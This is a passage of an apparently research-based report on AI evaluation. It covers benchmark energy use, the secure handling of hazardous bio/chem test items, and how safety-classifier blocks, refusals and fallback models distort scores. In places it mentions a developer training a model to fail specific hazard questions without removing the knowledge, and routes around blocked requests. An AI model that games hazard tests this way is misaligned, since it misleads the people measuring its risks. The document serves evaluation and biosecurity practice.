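*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 GPUs. The table compares some of its results with those of Luo and colleagues, who used a server with two GPUs of the B200's generation. The models are similar in size, with 32 and 27 billion parameters.

| Workload | Model | Energy counted | Joules per output token |
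|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, up to 512 requests at once | Qwen 3 32B | GPU | 0.15 |
| Reasoning, up to 128 at once | Qwen 3 32B | GPU | 0.31 |
| Chat, 16 new requests a second | Qwen3.8-27B | Whole server | 0.92 |
| Chat, 1 new request a second | Qwen3.8-27B | Whole server | 2.96 |
| Competition mathematics, one problem at a time | Qwen3.8-27B | Whole server | 29.8 |
| Software repair by an agent, one task at a time | Qwen3.8-27B | Whole server | 58.4 |

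The highest figure is almost 400 times the lowest. Counting the whole server explains less than a factor of two of that difference, and batching (processing many requests together) explains much of the rest. To produce a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory. In a batch, one fetch serves every request, so the power barely rises and each token takes less energy. Agents use more energy because the server keeps drawing power while the GPUs wait for a command to finish, and because the model has to process an ever longer history.

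Reasoning uses more energy mainly because it produces more text. Luo and colleagues switched Qwen's reasoning on and off for 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With reasoning, the average answer grew from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens and its energy use rose from 178 to 313 kilojoules, but the energy per token stayed the same to within 1%. Chung and colleagues found that long answers also raise the energy per token, because they fill the GPU's memory and fewer fit in a batch. Qwen 3 32B used twice as much energy per token when it reasoned. Its reasoning answers also had eleven times as many tokens, so each took 23 times the energy of a chat answer. Luo and colleagues' experiment could not show the batch effect because it ran one problem at a time.

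Multiplying the per-item results by the number of items gives about 7.4 kWh for the 500 problems of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, and 7.8 kWh for the 90 harder AIME problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent used about 0.83 kWh per task, or 42 kWh for the 50 tasks the researchers ran. At that rate, all 500 tasks would take 415 kWh. The medical runs of Sudhi and colleagues used 0.012 to 0.089 kWh each, thousands of times less than the full SWE-bench Verified set would.

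Measured energy use can differ greatly even on the same benchmark. *AgentStop* (2026) reports 3 watt-hours for a failed attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task on a consumer device. Luo and colleagues measured about 275 times as much per task. Their server drew 1,400 watts for an average of 35 minutes, while attempts on the consumer device took up to ten minutes at much lower power. The gap in energy per solved task may be smaller, because the agent on the consumer device solved only 18.8% of the tasks, but Luo and colleagues give no success rate for comparison.

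Some studies measure energy use but don't publish absolute figures. Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, ran CodeCarbon alongside standard evaluation software for 22 programming models, but reported each model's energy only on a scale from the best to the worst in the group, so readers can rank the models but can't tell how many kilowatt-hours any of them used.

### A worked example

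OpenAI's o1 generated about 44 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's seven benchmarks. The next table applies three of the measured energy rates to that total, with an assumed PUE of 1.2 and the German grid's carbon intensity of 328 grams per kWh. The last two columns multiply the results by 400 to represent 50 models tested eight times each.

| Rate used | One run | Emissions | 50 models, 8 repeats | Emissions |
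|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batched chat, 0.92 J | 13.5 kWh | 4.4 kg | 5.4 MWh | 1.8 tonnes |
| Reasoning, one at a time, 29.8 J | 437 kWh | 143 kg | 175 MWh | 57 tonnes |
| Agent, one at a time, 58.4 J | 857 kWh | 281 kg | 343 MWh | 112 tonnes |

An average US home uses very roughly 10,000 kWh (10 MWh) of electricity a year. One run of the suite uses as much as the home does in half a day at the low rate, or in a month at the high rate. All 400 runs use as much as the home does in half a year at the low rate, or in 34 years at the high rate.

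These rates come from one 27-billion-parameter model on one server, and a much larger model would probably use more energy per token at the same level of batching. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* assumes 24 joules per output token for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both figures fall within the range, but they are estimates for closed models. The low rate is too low for reasoning models, because their long answers limit the batch size.

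A commercial provider with many customers is probably nearer the low end of the range. A laboratory that sends items to its own server one at a time is near the high end, and it can cut its electricity use severalfold by sending many at once. Like batch discounts, this works well for static benchmarks, and it doesn't require dropping any items.

### Is evaluation negligible beside training and public use?

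Lakim and colleagues estimate that training Noor's largest model, with 13 billion parameters, took 22.9 MWh. Krupp and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500 MWh for training Meta's LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model that is small by current standards. The 50-model programme would use between a quarter and 15 times as much energy as training the Noor model. Because the programme covers 50 models, it is fairer to compare training with the eight runs needed to evaluate one model. Those runs would use 0.1 to 6.9 MWh, which is 0.5% to 30% of the energy for training the Noor model and 0.02% to 1.4% of the energy for training LLaMA-65B.

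Developers' own accounts of energy use could replace this arithmetic if they listed evaluation separately. The Noor account doesn't, though it includes even the researchers' laptops. Training the final models used 41.6 of the 59 MWh total, and research experiments, such as trying different data and settings, used 10.7 MWh. Some of those experiments must have involved testing. If testing had used all 10.7 MWh, it would have made up 18% of the total. The account may not include tests of the finished models.

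Broader statistics don't isolate evaluation either. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that inference accounts for about 60% of machine learning's energy use. Testing a finished model is also inference, so such an estimate would normally count it together with public use.

Public use of a popular model consumes far more energy than any plausible testing. Pathania and colleagues cite more than 2.5 billion requests a day for some language models, and an estimate of 0.42 watt-hours for a short prompt to GPT-4o. If every request used that much, a day's use would consume about 1,050 MWh. Eight runs of the example suite at the highest rate would consume about as much energy as nine minutes of that use.

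The energy use and carbon emissions of evaluation can therefore be negligible for a large, widely used model but substantial for a small one that few people use. Testing the Pythia project's many checkpoints is the clearest example of substantial use, as it is for financial cost.

For large models, repeated evaluation uses significant energy relative to training only when many organisations do it. Eight repeats by one evaluator use at most 1.4% of the energy used to train LLaMA-65B. If 100 organisations each ran the suite eight times on that model, they would use 685 MWh at the agent rate, which is more than training used, but only 11 MWh at the batched rate. Whether repeated testing makes evaluation's energy use significant therefore also depends on how the tests are run. A hundred tonnes of emissions is worth avoiding whatever share of a model's footprint it represents.

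### When the price misleads

An evaluation's price may not reflect its energy use, because electricity is a small part of the bill. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for the o1 run would cost between $1.35 and $86, while Artificial Analysis paid $2,767. The rest covers hardware, staff, research and profit, and a provider can recover more of these from some models than from others. OpenAI's price cut for o3, for example, did not by itself reduce the GPUs' power use.

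*Token Arena* (2026) gives an energy counterpart to the cost of a pass:

energy per correct answer = joules per token × tokens / accuracy

The cost of a correct answer reliably ranks models by energy use only if the price per joule (that cost divided by the energy used) is about the same for all of them. Evaluators can't check this for closed models.

Token counts can also be a misleading guide to energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compares three systems for repairing software, and the one with the fewest total tokens used the most energy. Totals combine new input, cached input and output, which need different amounts of computation.

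For tests that train models, GPU time is a better guide to energy use than tokens or price. Comparing four designs on The Well takes 3,840 hours on H100 GPUs, each rated at 700 watts, or up to 2.7 MWh before counting cooling and the rest of the server. Hugging Face calculated the cost at $9,600, which works out to about 0.28 kWh per dollar. The o1 run, at the batched rate, works out to about 0.005 kWh per dollar, a difference of more than 50 times, so the same conversion from price to energy can't be used for both.

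## How should harmful test items be stored, shared and reported?

A benchmark can do harm through its contents, so a question about nerve gas needs more careful handling than a grammar question of the same length, even though both use the same amount of money and electricity. An item may distress or demean the people who read it. It may be an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could enable harm. It may also leak into a model's training data, so that later scores measure memory instead of ability.

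An item can carry one of these dangers without the others. A test of whether a model recognises abuse might use social-media posts that insult an ethnic group. Reading many such posts is distressing, but they don't teach anyone how to injure people, and posts from an old public benchmark are no longer secret. A question about why a virus culture failed upsets nobody, but the answer might help someone overcome an obstacle to making a weapon. An algebra problem from a hidden exam is harmless to read and useless to a criminal, but the exam loses its value once models have trained on it.

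A warning lets readers decide whether to continue reading distressing text. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of harmful requests, opens with one. A warning does not reduce an information hazard, and it may even show a malicious reader where to look. Secrecy helps against both information hazards and leaks, but information hazards require it for longer. Evaluators can publish an algebra exam once they have a replacement, but a dangerous laboratory method remains dangerous after evaluators stop using the test.

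### Why answers and logs need more protection than questions

A test question that asks for harmful instructions can need less censoring than its answer, because the question doesn't contain the instructions. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) invented an item to show how an evaluator might censor one before publishing it. The question asks for a way to modify a pathogen, and they blacked out only the pathogen's name and the trait to be changed. In the sample answer, they blacked out the gene, the modification and about 1,050 words of procedure.

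The answer key to a multiple-choice test adds less, because the right answer is already among the options, but it can still matter if the knowledge is rare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a virology test whose questions are not supposed to be findable on the internet. This makes the test good, since a model can't have memorised them from a web page. But if the answers aren't online either, publishing the key would make them available there.

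A full log can be more dangerous than the answer key because it contains many attempts at each question, some by very capable models, with the judge's grade beside each one. Without the grades, someone looking for harmful instructions would have to work out which responses were right. AILuminate's software stores every prompt, response and verdict in a single record of the run. If a system gave unacceptable responses to 1% of 12,000 prompts, that record would contain 120 of them, already labelled.

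A set of test items can also be more hazardous than any item in it. Ghosh and colleagues' guidelines for graders permit responses that repeat common knowledge, but not ones that assemble available facts into a plan of action. A benchmark that covers every stage of making a weapon could come close to such a plan, even if each question looks harmless. Reviewers therefore need to assess the set as a whole as well as each item.

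### From first draft to deletion

| Stage | Who can see the item | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Authors and outside suppliers | Rules on topics, confidentiality agreements |
| Hazard review | Subject experts and lawyers | Small groups, separate storage for rejected items |
| Storage | Anyone who holds the key | Encryption, personal accounts, a record of each access |
| Transmission | Providers of the subject model and the judge | Encrypted connection, contract terms |
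| Output and grading | Providers, evaluator, human checkers | A judge on the evaluator's own machines |
| Logs | Evaluator's staff, anyone who repeats the analysis | Separate files for scores and text |
| Publication | Everyone | Redaction, safer substitute questions |
| Deletion | Anyone who kept a copy | Deadlines, written confirmation from each holder |

Harmful test items are often poorly protected at first, because drafts sit in emails and shared documents before anyone has decided how hazardous they are. Three outside suppliers provided the prompts for AILuminate, so copies existed from the start outside MLCommons, the non-profit that runs the benchmark.

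Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) reviewed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the researchers immediately dropped them. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the set against US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

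During this work the researchers removed 122 biology questions and kept them as a private test. This left them with a short file containing only questions too sensitive to publish, which needs better protection than the benchmark it came from. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* raises a similar worry about gathering hazardous text to remove it from models, since someone could leak or steal the collection.

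Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. This protects the files on a lost laptop or stolen disk, but not from a thief who also has the key or a staff member's password. The evaluator also has to decrypt the items before every run, which leaves them readable during the run. Sometimes the key isn't meant to be secret. For example, a copy of WMDP's project notes on Ecosyste.ms, a site that catalogues open software, gives a password next to a download link. A published password can stop programs that automatically collect web text for training, but anyone who reads the page can use it.

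An encrypted connection protects a test item from eavesdroppers on its way to the provider, but the provider must decrypt the item for the model to answer it. The evaluator then depends on contract terms, such as a promise not to train on the items and to delete them after a certain number of days, and usually can't check whether the provider complies.

The judge's provider may receive the most hazardous package of all, because a grading call like ADeLe's combines the item, the response and the reference answer. An evaluator can run an open judge model locally instead, or use multiple-choice items, which a simple program can mark without sending the key anywhere. (Providers' safety filters may also block hazardous calls, which affects the scores.)

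The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping full logs, but this conflicts with the safest way to handle hazardous answers. Splitting the log reduces the conflict. Scores, settings, token counts and item numbers can stay in an ordinary file for years, since they are enough to recalculate averages and error margins. The text of items and responses can go into an encrypted file that few people can read, with a deletion date that gives outside reviewers time to check the grading.

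Reviewers also need to know that nobody has changed the secret file. The evaluator can publish the file's hash on the day of the run. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different code. An auditor who opens the file later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. If evaluators hash items one at a time, they should first add a long random string to each, because otherwise someone could guess the wording of a short item and confirm the guess by hashing it.

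Backups, providers and reviewers may still have copies after the file is deleted, so the evaluator needs a list of everyone who received the text. If a developer has trained a model on the text, deleting files won't remove what the model learned. Researchers are working on unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues used it to lower one small model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. However, unlearning removes whole topics rather than individual test items, and they found that it doesn't stop someone with a copy of an open model from teaching the model the material again.

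### Canary strings and gated downloads

Authors who publish a test can mark every file with a canary string, a unique code that is usually long and random. Developers can then keep the test out of their training data by discarding any document that contains the code. An evaluator can also use the code to check for a leak by giving a model the first half and asking for the rest. If 16 random hexadecimal characters are missing, a model that has never seen the code has about one chance in 18 billion billion of completing it correctly.

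A canary string fails if developers don't filter for it, or if someone copies, translates or photographs the questions without it. Testing whether a model can recite the string can also mislead. A model may have learned the string from a web page about the benchmark without ever seeing a question. Or it may have trained on the questions but be unable to recite the string, or be trained not to. Canary strings don't protect against information hazards either, because human readers can ignore them.

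Gated access means that people must identify themselves, and often state a purpose and accept conditions, before they can download a test. This keeps out crawlers and casual readers and gives the authors a list of recipients. But anyone who downloads the file can pass it on, and a well-prepared impostor may get access more easily than an honest student who doesn't have an email address from a well-known university.

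### Three ways to release a test

WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and AILuminate combine these protections in different ways.

| | WMDP | VCT | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks | Solving problems in virology experiments | Resistance to harmful requests |
| Size at launch | 4,157 questions | 322 questions | 24,000 prompts |
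| Later size or changes | 3,668 questions | 279 questions | Reserve prompts can replace used ones |
| Public | The whole benchmark | Examples and scores | 1,200 practice prompts |
| Not public | 122 rejected questions | The full question set | 10,800 practice prompts (on request), 12,000 official prompts |

Li and colleagues could publish WMDP because its questions test knowledge related to the hazardous knowledge without stating the hazardous knowledge itself. These proxy questions may ask about an earlier step, a neighbouring subject or a single component. Similarly, a tester might ask how a combination lock works to find out whether someone could crack safes, without publishing a method for doing so.

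The researchers checked the proxy with the 122 rejected questions. Two open models had similar accuracy on those and the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. This evidence is encouraging but rough, because a score of 65% on 122 questions has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the comparison could miss a difference of several points.

A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that it could help, because it may be unable to turn separate facts into working steps. Publishing the questions makes both results harder to interpret. A model trained on them may score high without knowing much else, and a developer could train a model to fail these particular questions without removing the knowledge they are meant to test.

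In April 2024, soon after WMDP's release, the researchers removed some computer-security questions that were too long and some biology questions with too little potential for misuse. The conference version, also called *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 12% fewer questions than the original, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

VCT comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which also led the work on WMDP. At launch in 2025, it had 322 questions developed with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Skill at fixing failed experiments helps both vaccine researchers and people who want to make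 a weapon.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the full VCT as a set of 279 questions that excludes explicitly hazardous material, so restricting access to the test adds a second layer of protection. Beam's developers left out 172 questions that need images, so their score covers only the other 107. Without these details, a reader could easily mistake VCT scores from two different years for results on the same test.

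Outsiders see VCT mainly through its results. Three leading developers reported scores on versions of it in spring 2025. SecureBio also tests models itself, including unreleased ones, and publishes the scores on a dashboard. When SecureBio runs the test, the developer doesn't need the answer key, although the developer's computers still process the questions.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has a practice set and a hidden set, each with 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Each set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories, such as violent crime, weapons and hate. Developers use the practice set to find faults, and MLCommons uses the hidden set to give grades. MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice set under a licence that allows reuse, and provides the rest on request. Version 1.0 was in English only, with French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese versions planned.

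The practice and official prompts come from the same pool, so a system that hasn't trained on either set should do about equally well on both. If it gives unacceptable responses to 1% of all such prompts, the difference between its two results has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. A system that gives unacceptable responses to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the official ones has almost certainly learned the practice prompts.

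That comparison can't detect a system that has learned both sets. MLCommons has to send the official prompts to the system it is grading, so a provider could recover them from its own logs. MLCommons can partly address this by rotating in the reserve prompts and watching for a drop in performance. But if they closely resemble the old prompts, training on the old ones may improve the grade without making the system safer against other requests.

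MLCommons also keeps its judge secret. The judge is a group of language models, and a developer with a copy could use it to block every response that would lose marks. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't examine the judge, even though Ghosh and colleagues believe its mistakes are the largest source of error in the grades.

### What a reader needs when the items stay secret

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. It has 28 criteria for model reports, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. The criteria cover the threat each test relates to, how its authors built and graded it, how the evaluators prompted the model, the results, a comparison with human experts, and the conclusions. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer can meet all the criteria with a full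 description of a bad test.

Most of this information, such as the number of items, reveals nothing dangerous. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. A model that gets half of 33 questions right has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, so readers who know the number of items can tell not to rely on small differences in scores.

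Publishing the answer format is equally harmless. In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on an early version of VCT in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, which requires finding all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would conclude that o3 was no more capable than o1 in virology.

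A reader also needs to know whether the developer switched off the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer scores low even on questions it could answer correctly. Human scores also help readers interpret the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest. The comparison favors Gemini on VCT, because the humans answered the harder format of that test.

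The developer should also explain in advance which score would count as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a threshold chosen after the results are in is much less convincing. In STREAM's invented example, the evaluators register beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science student, would rule out expert skill.

STREAM asks for at least one sample item and answer, with the hazardous parts redacted and a note on how typical the item is. The sample shows readers whether the test requires recalling facts or producing a plan. If some other detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The statement is more useful if it lists what the reviewers saw, because reading ten questions is much less thorough than checking every item,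 answer and grade.

Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report. The description of any single test usually met far fewer, and never more than five in the Gemini report. No report gave a sample question, fully described how the evaluators had prompted the model, or stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong. STREAM didn't exist when the developers wrote these reports in early 2025, so the gaps don't show that they refused to provide the information.

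In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It distinguishes between information for the public, for trusted experts, and for nobody outside the company, and recommends sharing information with a wider group only if there is high confidence that doing so is safe. The Forum also worries about attention hazards, in which a report contains no dangerous details but draws malicious readers' attention to a promising idea. The tiers reflect the views of companies that also have commercial reasons for secrecy, so a reader may reasonably ask for an outside opinion on what is kept inside the company.

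Official guidance is less specific about secret items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that models train on them. It also tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, which they can't do with a test they aren't allowed to see. The Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. Only people with access to a secret test can reproduce its results.

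### Openness, trusted reviewers and audited access

Publishing test questions openly helps people find errors in them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question in WMDP before its release, but a reader, Timothée Chauvin, later found a fault in how the computer-security set shuffled its answer options, and people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI pointed out biology questions with little potential for misuse. Public questions also let any researcher test an unlearning method and compare it with earlier ones. Li and colleagues created WMDP partly because existing tests were private, which held back such work.

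The argument for restriction is that publication can't be undone, whereas a secret question can still be released later. Leaks also waste money, because a test needs replacing once models have memorised its answers. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 per question.

The case for openness seems stronger in the long run for items that are merely distressing or only need to be kept out of training data. Evaluators can publish these with a warning, or after retiring the test. For information hazards, the case for restriction is stronger. WMDP's corrections don't refute it, because a trusted reviewer with full access could also find shuffled options and badly chosen questions, though a few reviewers might not find as many faults as the whole internet would.

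Trusted reviewers also need to be independent. In its published rules for assessing models, SecureBio promises to disclose whether a developer paid for the work, to refuse any payment that depends on the result, and to report when it had too little access to a model. These promises are useful, and SecureBio can be a trusted tester of other people's models. But it helped to create VCT, so someone else needs to check VCT itself.

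Audited access would let more people check a test without giving them copies of it. A researcher would log in to the evaluator's computer, read items or run an analysis there, and take away only approved results, while the system recorded every action. Li and colleagues propose something similar for models, where the developer would offer the full version only to users whose identity and intentions it had verified. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) draws on expert interviews to describe how such arrangements might work for biological software.

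With audited access, a critic could check an answer key or regrade a sample of responses, which a reviewer's written statement doesn't allow. A developer that approves only friendly researchers gains little credibility, so an outside body could decide who gets access instead. Audited access also can't stop a user from memorising an answer or photographing the screen, and the record of what they opened may only help to identify them afterwards. Even audited access may be too wide for the few most dangerous answers.

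## What happens when safety filters block test items?

When evaluators send harmful test items to a model, some don't get an answer. Providers use safety classifiers, separate systems that block or flag requests and responses that seem dangerous. A question about malware can trigger one even when it comes from a benchmark. Many models also refuse some requests themselves. Blocks and refusals leave gaps in the results, and on one science test, how evaluators filled those gaps moved a model from second place to 94th.

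### Four events that look alike

| Event | What the evaluator receives | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The subject model refuses | Ordinary text that declines the task | A refusal, with its full text |
| A safety classifier blocks the request or response | An empty or unfinished reply with a code | A block, with its policy area and the step at which it happened |
| Another model answers instead | An ordinary answer | Both models' names, and the steps each one handled |
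| The judge declines to grade | No grade | An ungraded answer, for a human to mark |

Evaluation software can easily confuse these events. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says the company's API returns a model's own refusal as normal text and a classifier block as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". In a batch, a blocked item is also marked "succeeded", so a program that looks only for errors will miss every block. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, apparently an older page, says the model's own refusals have the same stop reason as blocks, so evaluators should read a few responses with that stop reason before relying on it to identify blocks.

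According to *Fallbacks*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, a refused task goes on to scoring unless evaluators plan for refusals. It typically gets a zero, like a task the model tried and failed. Evaluators can set Inspect to report an error instead, and can choose different settings for the judge and the subject model.

Evaluators should record each block or refusal before deciding how to score it, because the right score depends on the purpose of the test. A safe system should usually refuse the harmful requests in the AILuminate benchmark, but a refusal on a virology exam prevents evaluators from measuring the model's knowledge.

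When a judge declines to grade an answer, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the answer was right. In a safety test, the judge may decline the worst answers most often. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses to harmful requests and 30 of them are unsafe. If the judge declines to grade 20 responses, 15 of them unsafe, the evaluator sees 15 unsafe responses among the remaining 980 and reports a rate of 1.5% instead of the true 3%.

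### Why the losses are not random

ADeLe lost 171 items, 0.9% of those left at that stage, because GPT-4o gave them no usable label. OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged some, and for others GPT-4o's reply was not in the expected format. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many were lost for each reason.

A loss this small would change a model's overall score by less than one point. It matters more if the lost items share a subject. ADeLe's final collection has 1,723 items from the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench. If all 171 lost items had come from there, that part of the test would have lost about 9% of its items. All 15 subject models still took the same reduced test, because the items were lost before any of them took it. A filter on one subject model distorts a comparison more, because it removes items from only that model's test.

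Safety classifiers block requests by subject. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists four specific policy areas and a general one for other harms. One covers cyberattacks and another covers biological harm. A third covers help with building competing AI models, which could affect benchmarks where agents do machine-learning research. The fourth covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, so it may block a prompt for reasons unrelated to the test item. A labelling prompt like ADeLe's, which asks for step-by-step reasoning before the score, might trigger this classifier in a current Claude model even if the item were about grammar.

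The blocking rate varies widely between benchmarks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with new classifiers, and found that the classifiers intervened in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Most of the affected tasks were science questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a rate of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of office and professional tasks. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026).

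With agents, the length of a task matters too. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, on biology tasks. On most of the company's benchmarks, the majority of blocks came after the agent had begun its analysis. The median rollout blocked at that stage had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. The classifiers stopped harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. If a classifier had a hypothetical 1% chance of stopping an agent at each step, independent of the other steps, it would stop about 10% of 10-step rollouts and 63% of 100-step ones. The remaining rollouts would then be shorter on average, and probably easier, than the full set.

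### How far off can the score be?

Suppose a safety filter blocks 50 of the 1,000 items in a test, and the model answers 760 of the other 950 correctly. If the evaluator leaves out the blocked items, the reported score is 760/950, or 80%.

The score on all 1,000 items depends on the 50 answers that nobody saw. With N items, B blocks and C correct answers, the two extremes are

lowest score = C / N

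highest score = (C + B) / N

The model's score would be 760/1,000 = 76% if it had failed all 50 blocked items and 810/1,000 = 81% if it had passed them all. The distance between the two always equals the share of blocked items, here 5 points. The reported 80% lies near the top of the range because leaving the items out amounts to assuming that the model would have got 80% of them right. When a reported score is high, that assumption can overstate the score by more than it can understate it, here by up to 4 points compared with 1.

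These bounds require no assumption about which items the filter blocked. They do not include sampling error, which adds further uncertainty if the 1,000 items represent a larger set of possible questions.

An evaluator who knows something about the blocked items can estimate where the score falls within the bounds. If similar models got 60% of these 50 items right, a reasonable estimate is (760 + 30)/1,000 = 79%. This estimate should appear beside the bounds, because the model being tested may perform differently from the others on the blocked items.

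The bounds describe what the model could do without the filter. Counting each block as a failure instead shows how often an ordinary user would get a correct answer, which is 76% of the time.

### How blocking reverses a ranking

In the next example, a filter blocks the 200 hardest items for model B and none for model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary items | 660 correct (82.5%) | 640 correct (80%) |
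| 200 hard items | 120 correct (60%) | All blocked |
| Score on the items answered | 78% | 80% |

Model B ranks first even though A scored 2.5 points higher on the 800 shared items, because the hard items lowered A's average and the filter kept them out of B's. But the shared items include only ordinary ones. B's score on the whole test lies between 64% and 84%, and A's 78% falls inside that range, so the data can't show which model is better overall.

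Counting blocks as failures can produce the opposite error, ranking a capable model far too low. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted those questions as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus's correct answers therefore accounted for almost 38 points of the higher score. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

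### What "with fallback" means

A fallback is a second model that answers when a classifier blocks a request to the first. Artificial Analysis used Anthropic's fallback mechanism for Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the second model, and counted Opus 4.8's answers in Fable's score, so an entry marked "with fallback" is a combined score for both models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable and Opus 4.8 together scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus alone. Opus answered the 9% of questions on which Fable was blocked. If it got those right at its usual rate of at most 46%, it contributed about 4 points. Fable would then score about 49% with every block counted as a failure, still about 3 points ahead of Opus alone.

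Later entries have a slightly different label. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists Fable 5.1 as "Default Fallback", which probably refers to a setting in Anthropic's API. With this setting, Anthropic chooses the second model based on the policy area, and if it recommends none for that area, the request stays blocked. Anthropic's recommendations can change, so readers can't determine from the label alone which models produced the score. Fable 5.1's score of 53 on the Intelligence Index, which ties it with GPT-6 Astra, has this label.

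After a conversation falls back once, Anthropic can send its later requests straight to the second model for about an hour, so one flagged command early in an agent's rollout may leave most of the work to the weaker model. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, but when evaluators tested Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry.

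The results for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench are an extreme case. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when every assisted task counted as a failure. Those percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks.

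| Way of scoring | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted tasks count as failures | 28 / 262 | 10.7% |
| Assisted tasks count as scored | 60 / 262 | 22.9% |
| Only the tasks Fable 5.1 did alone | 28 / 67 | 41.8% |
| Highest possible score for Fable 5.1 | (28 + 195) / 262 | 85.1% |

The same run could support a claim of 11% or of 42%. For someone choosing a tool, 22.9% is the most useful figure if they will use the same fallback models. None of these scores measures what Fable 5.1 could do on the whole benchmark by itself, and the bounds, from 10.7% to 85.1%, are too wide to be useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, only 23 of 267 tasks were assisted, so the bounds are narrower, from 79.0% to 87.6%.

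Artificial Analysis's general rule for failed calls allows up to 30 retries, after which staff review the question by hand. The company doesn't publish results distorted by persistent technical failures. If every available API for a closed model blocks a question, the model may lose the mark. Artificial Analysis calls this effect immaterial, which is believable for a model with few blocks but would not have been true of Fable 5 without a fallback.

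Blocks can also cost money. When Anthropic's classifiers stop a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it if the policy area is biology, competing AI models or internal reasoning, but not if it is cyber harm. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked 300-token question costs 0.3 cents, and a blocked grading call the size of PaperBench's, about 120,000 tokens, would cost $1.20. Inspect's cost estimates can be too low for runs with blocked requests, because when a fallback model answers, the API doesn't report the policy area that determines whether the blocked attempt was free.

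### Which version did the evaluator test?

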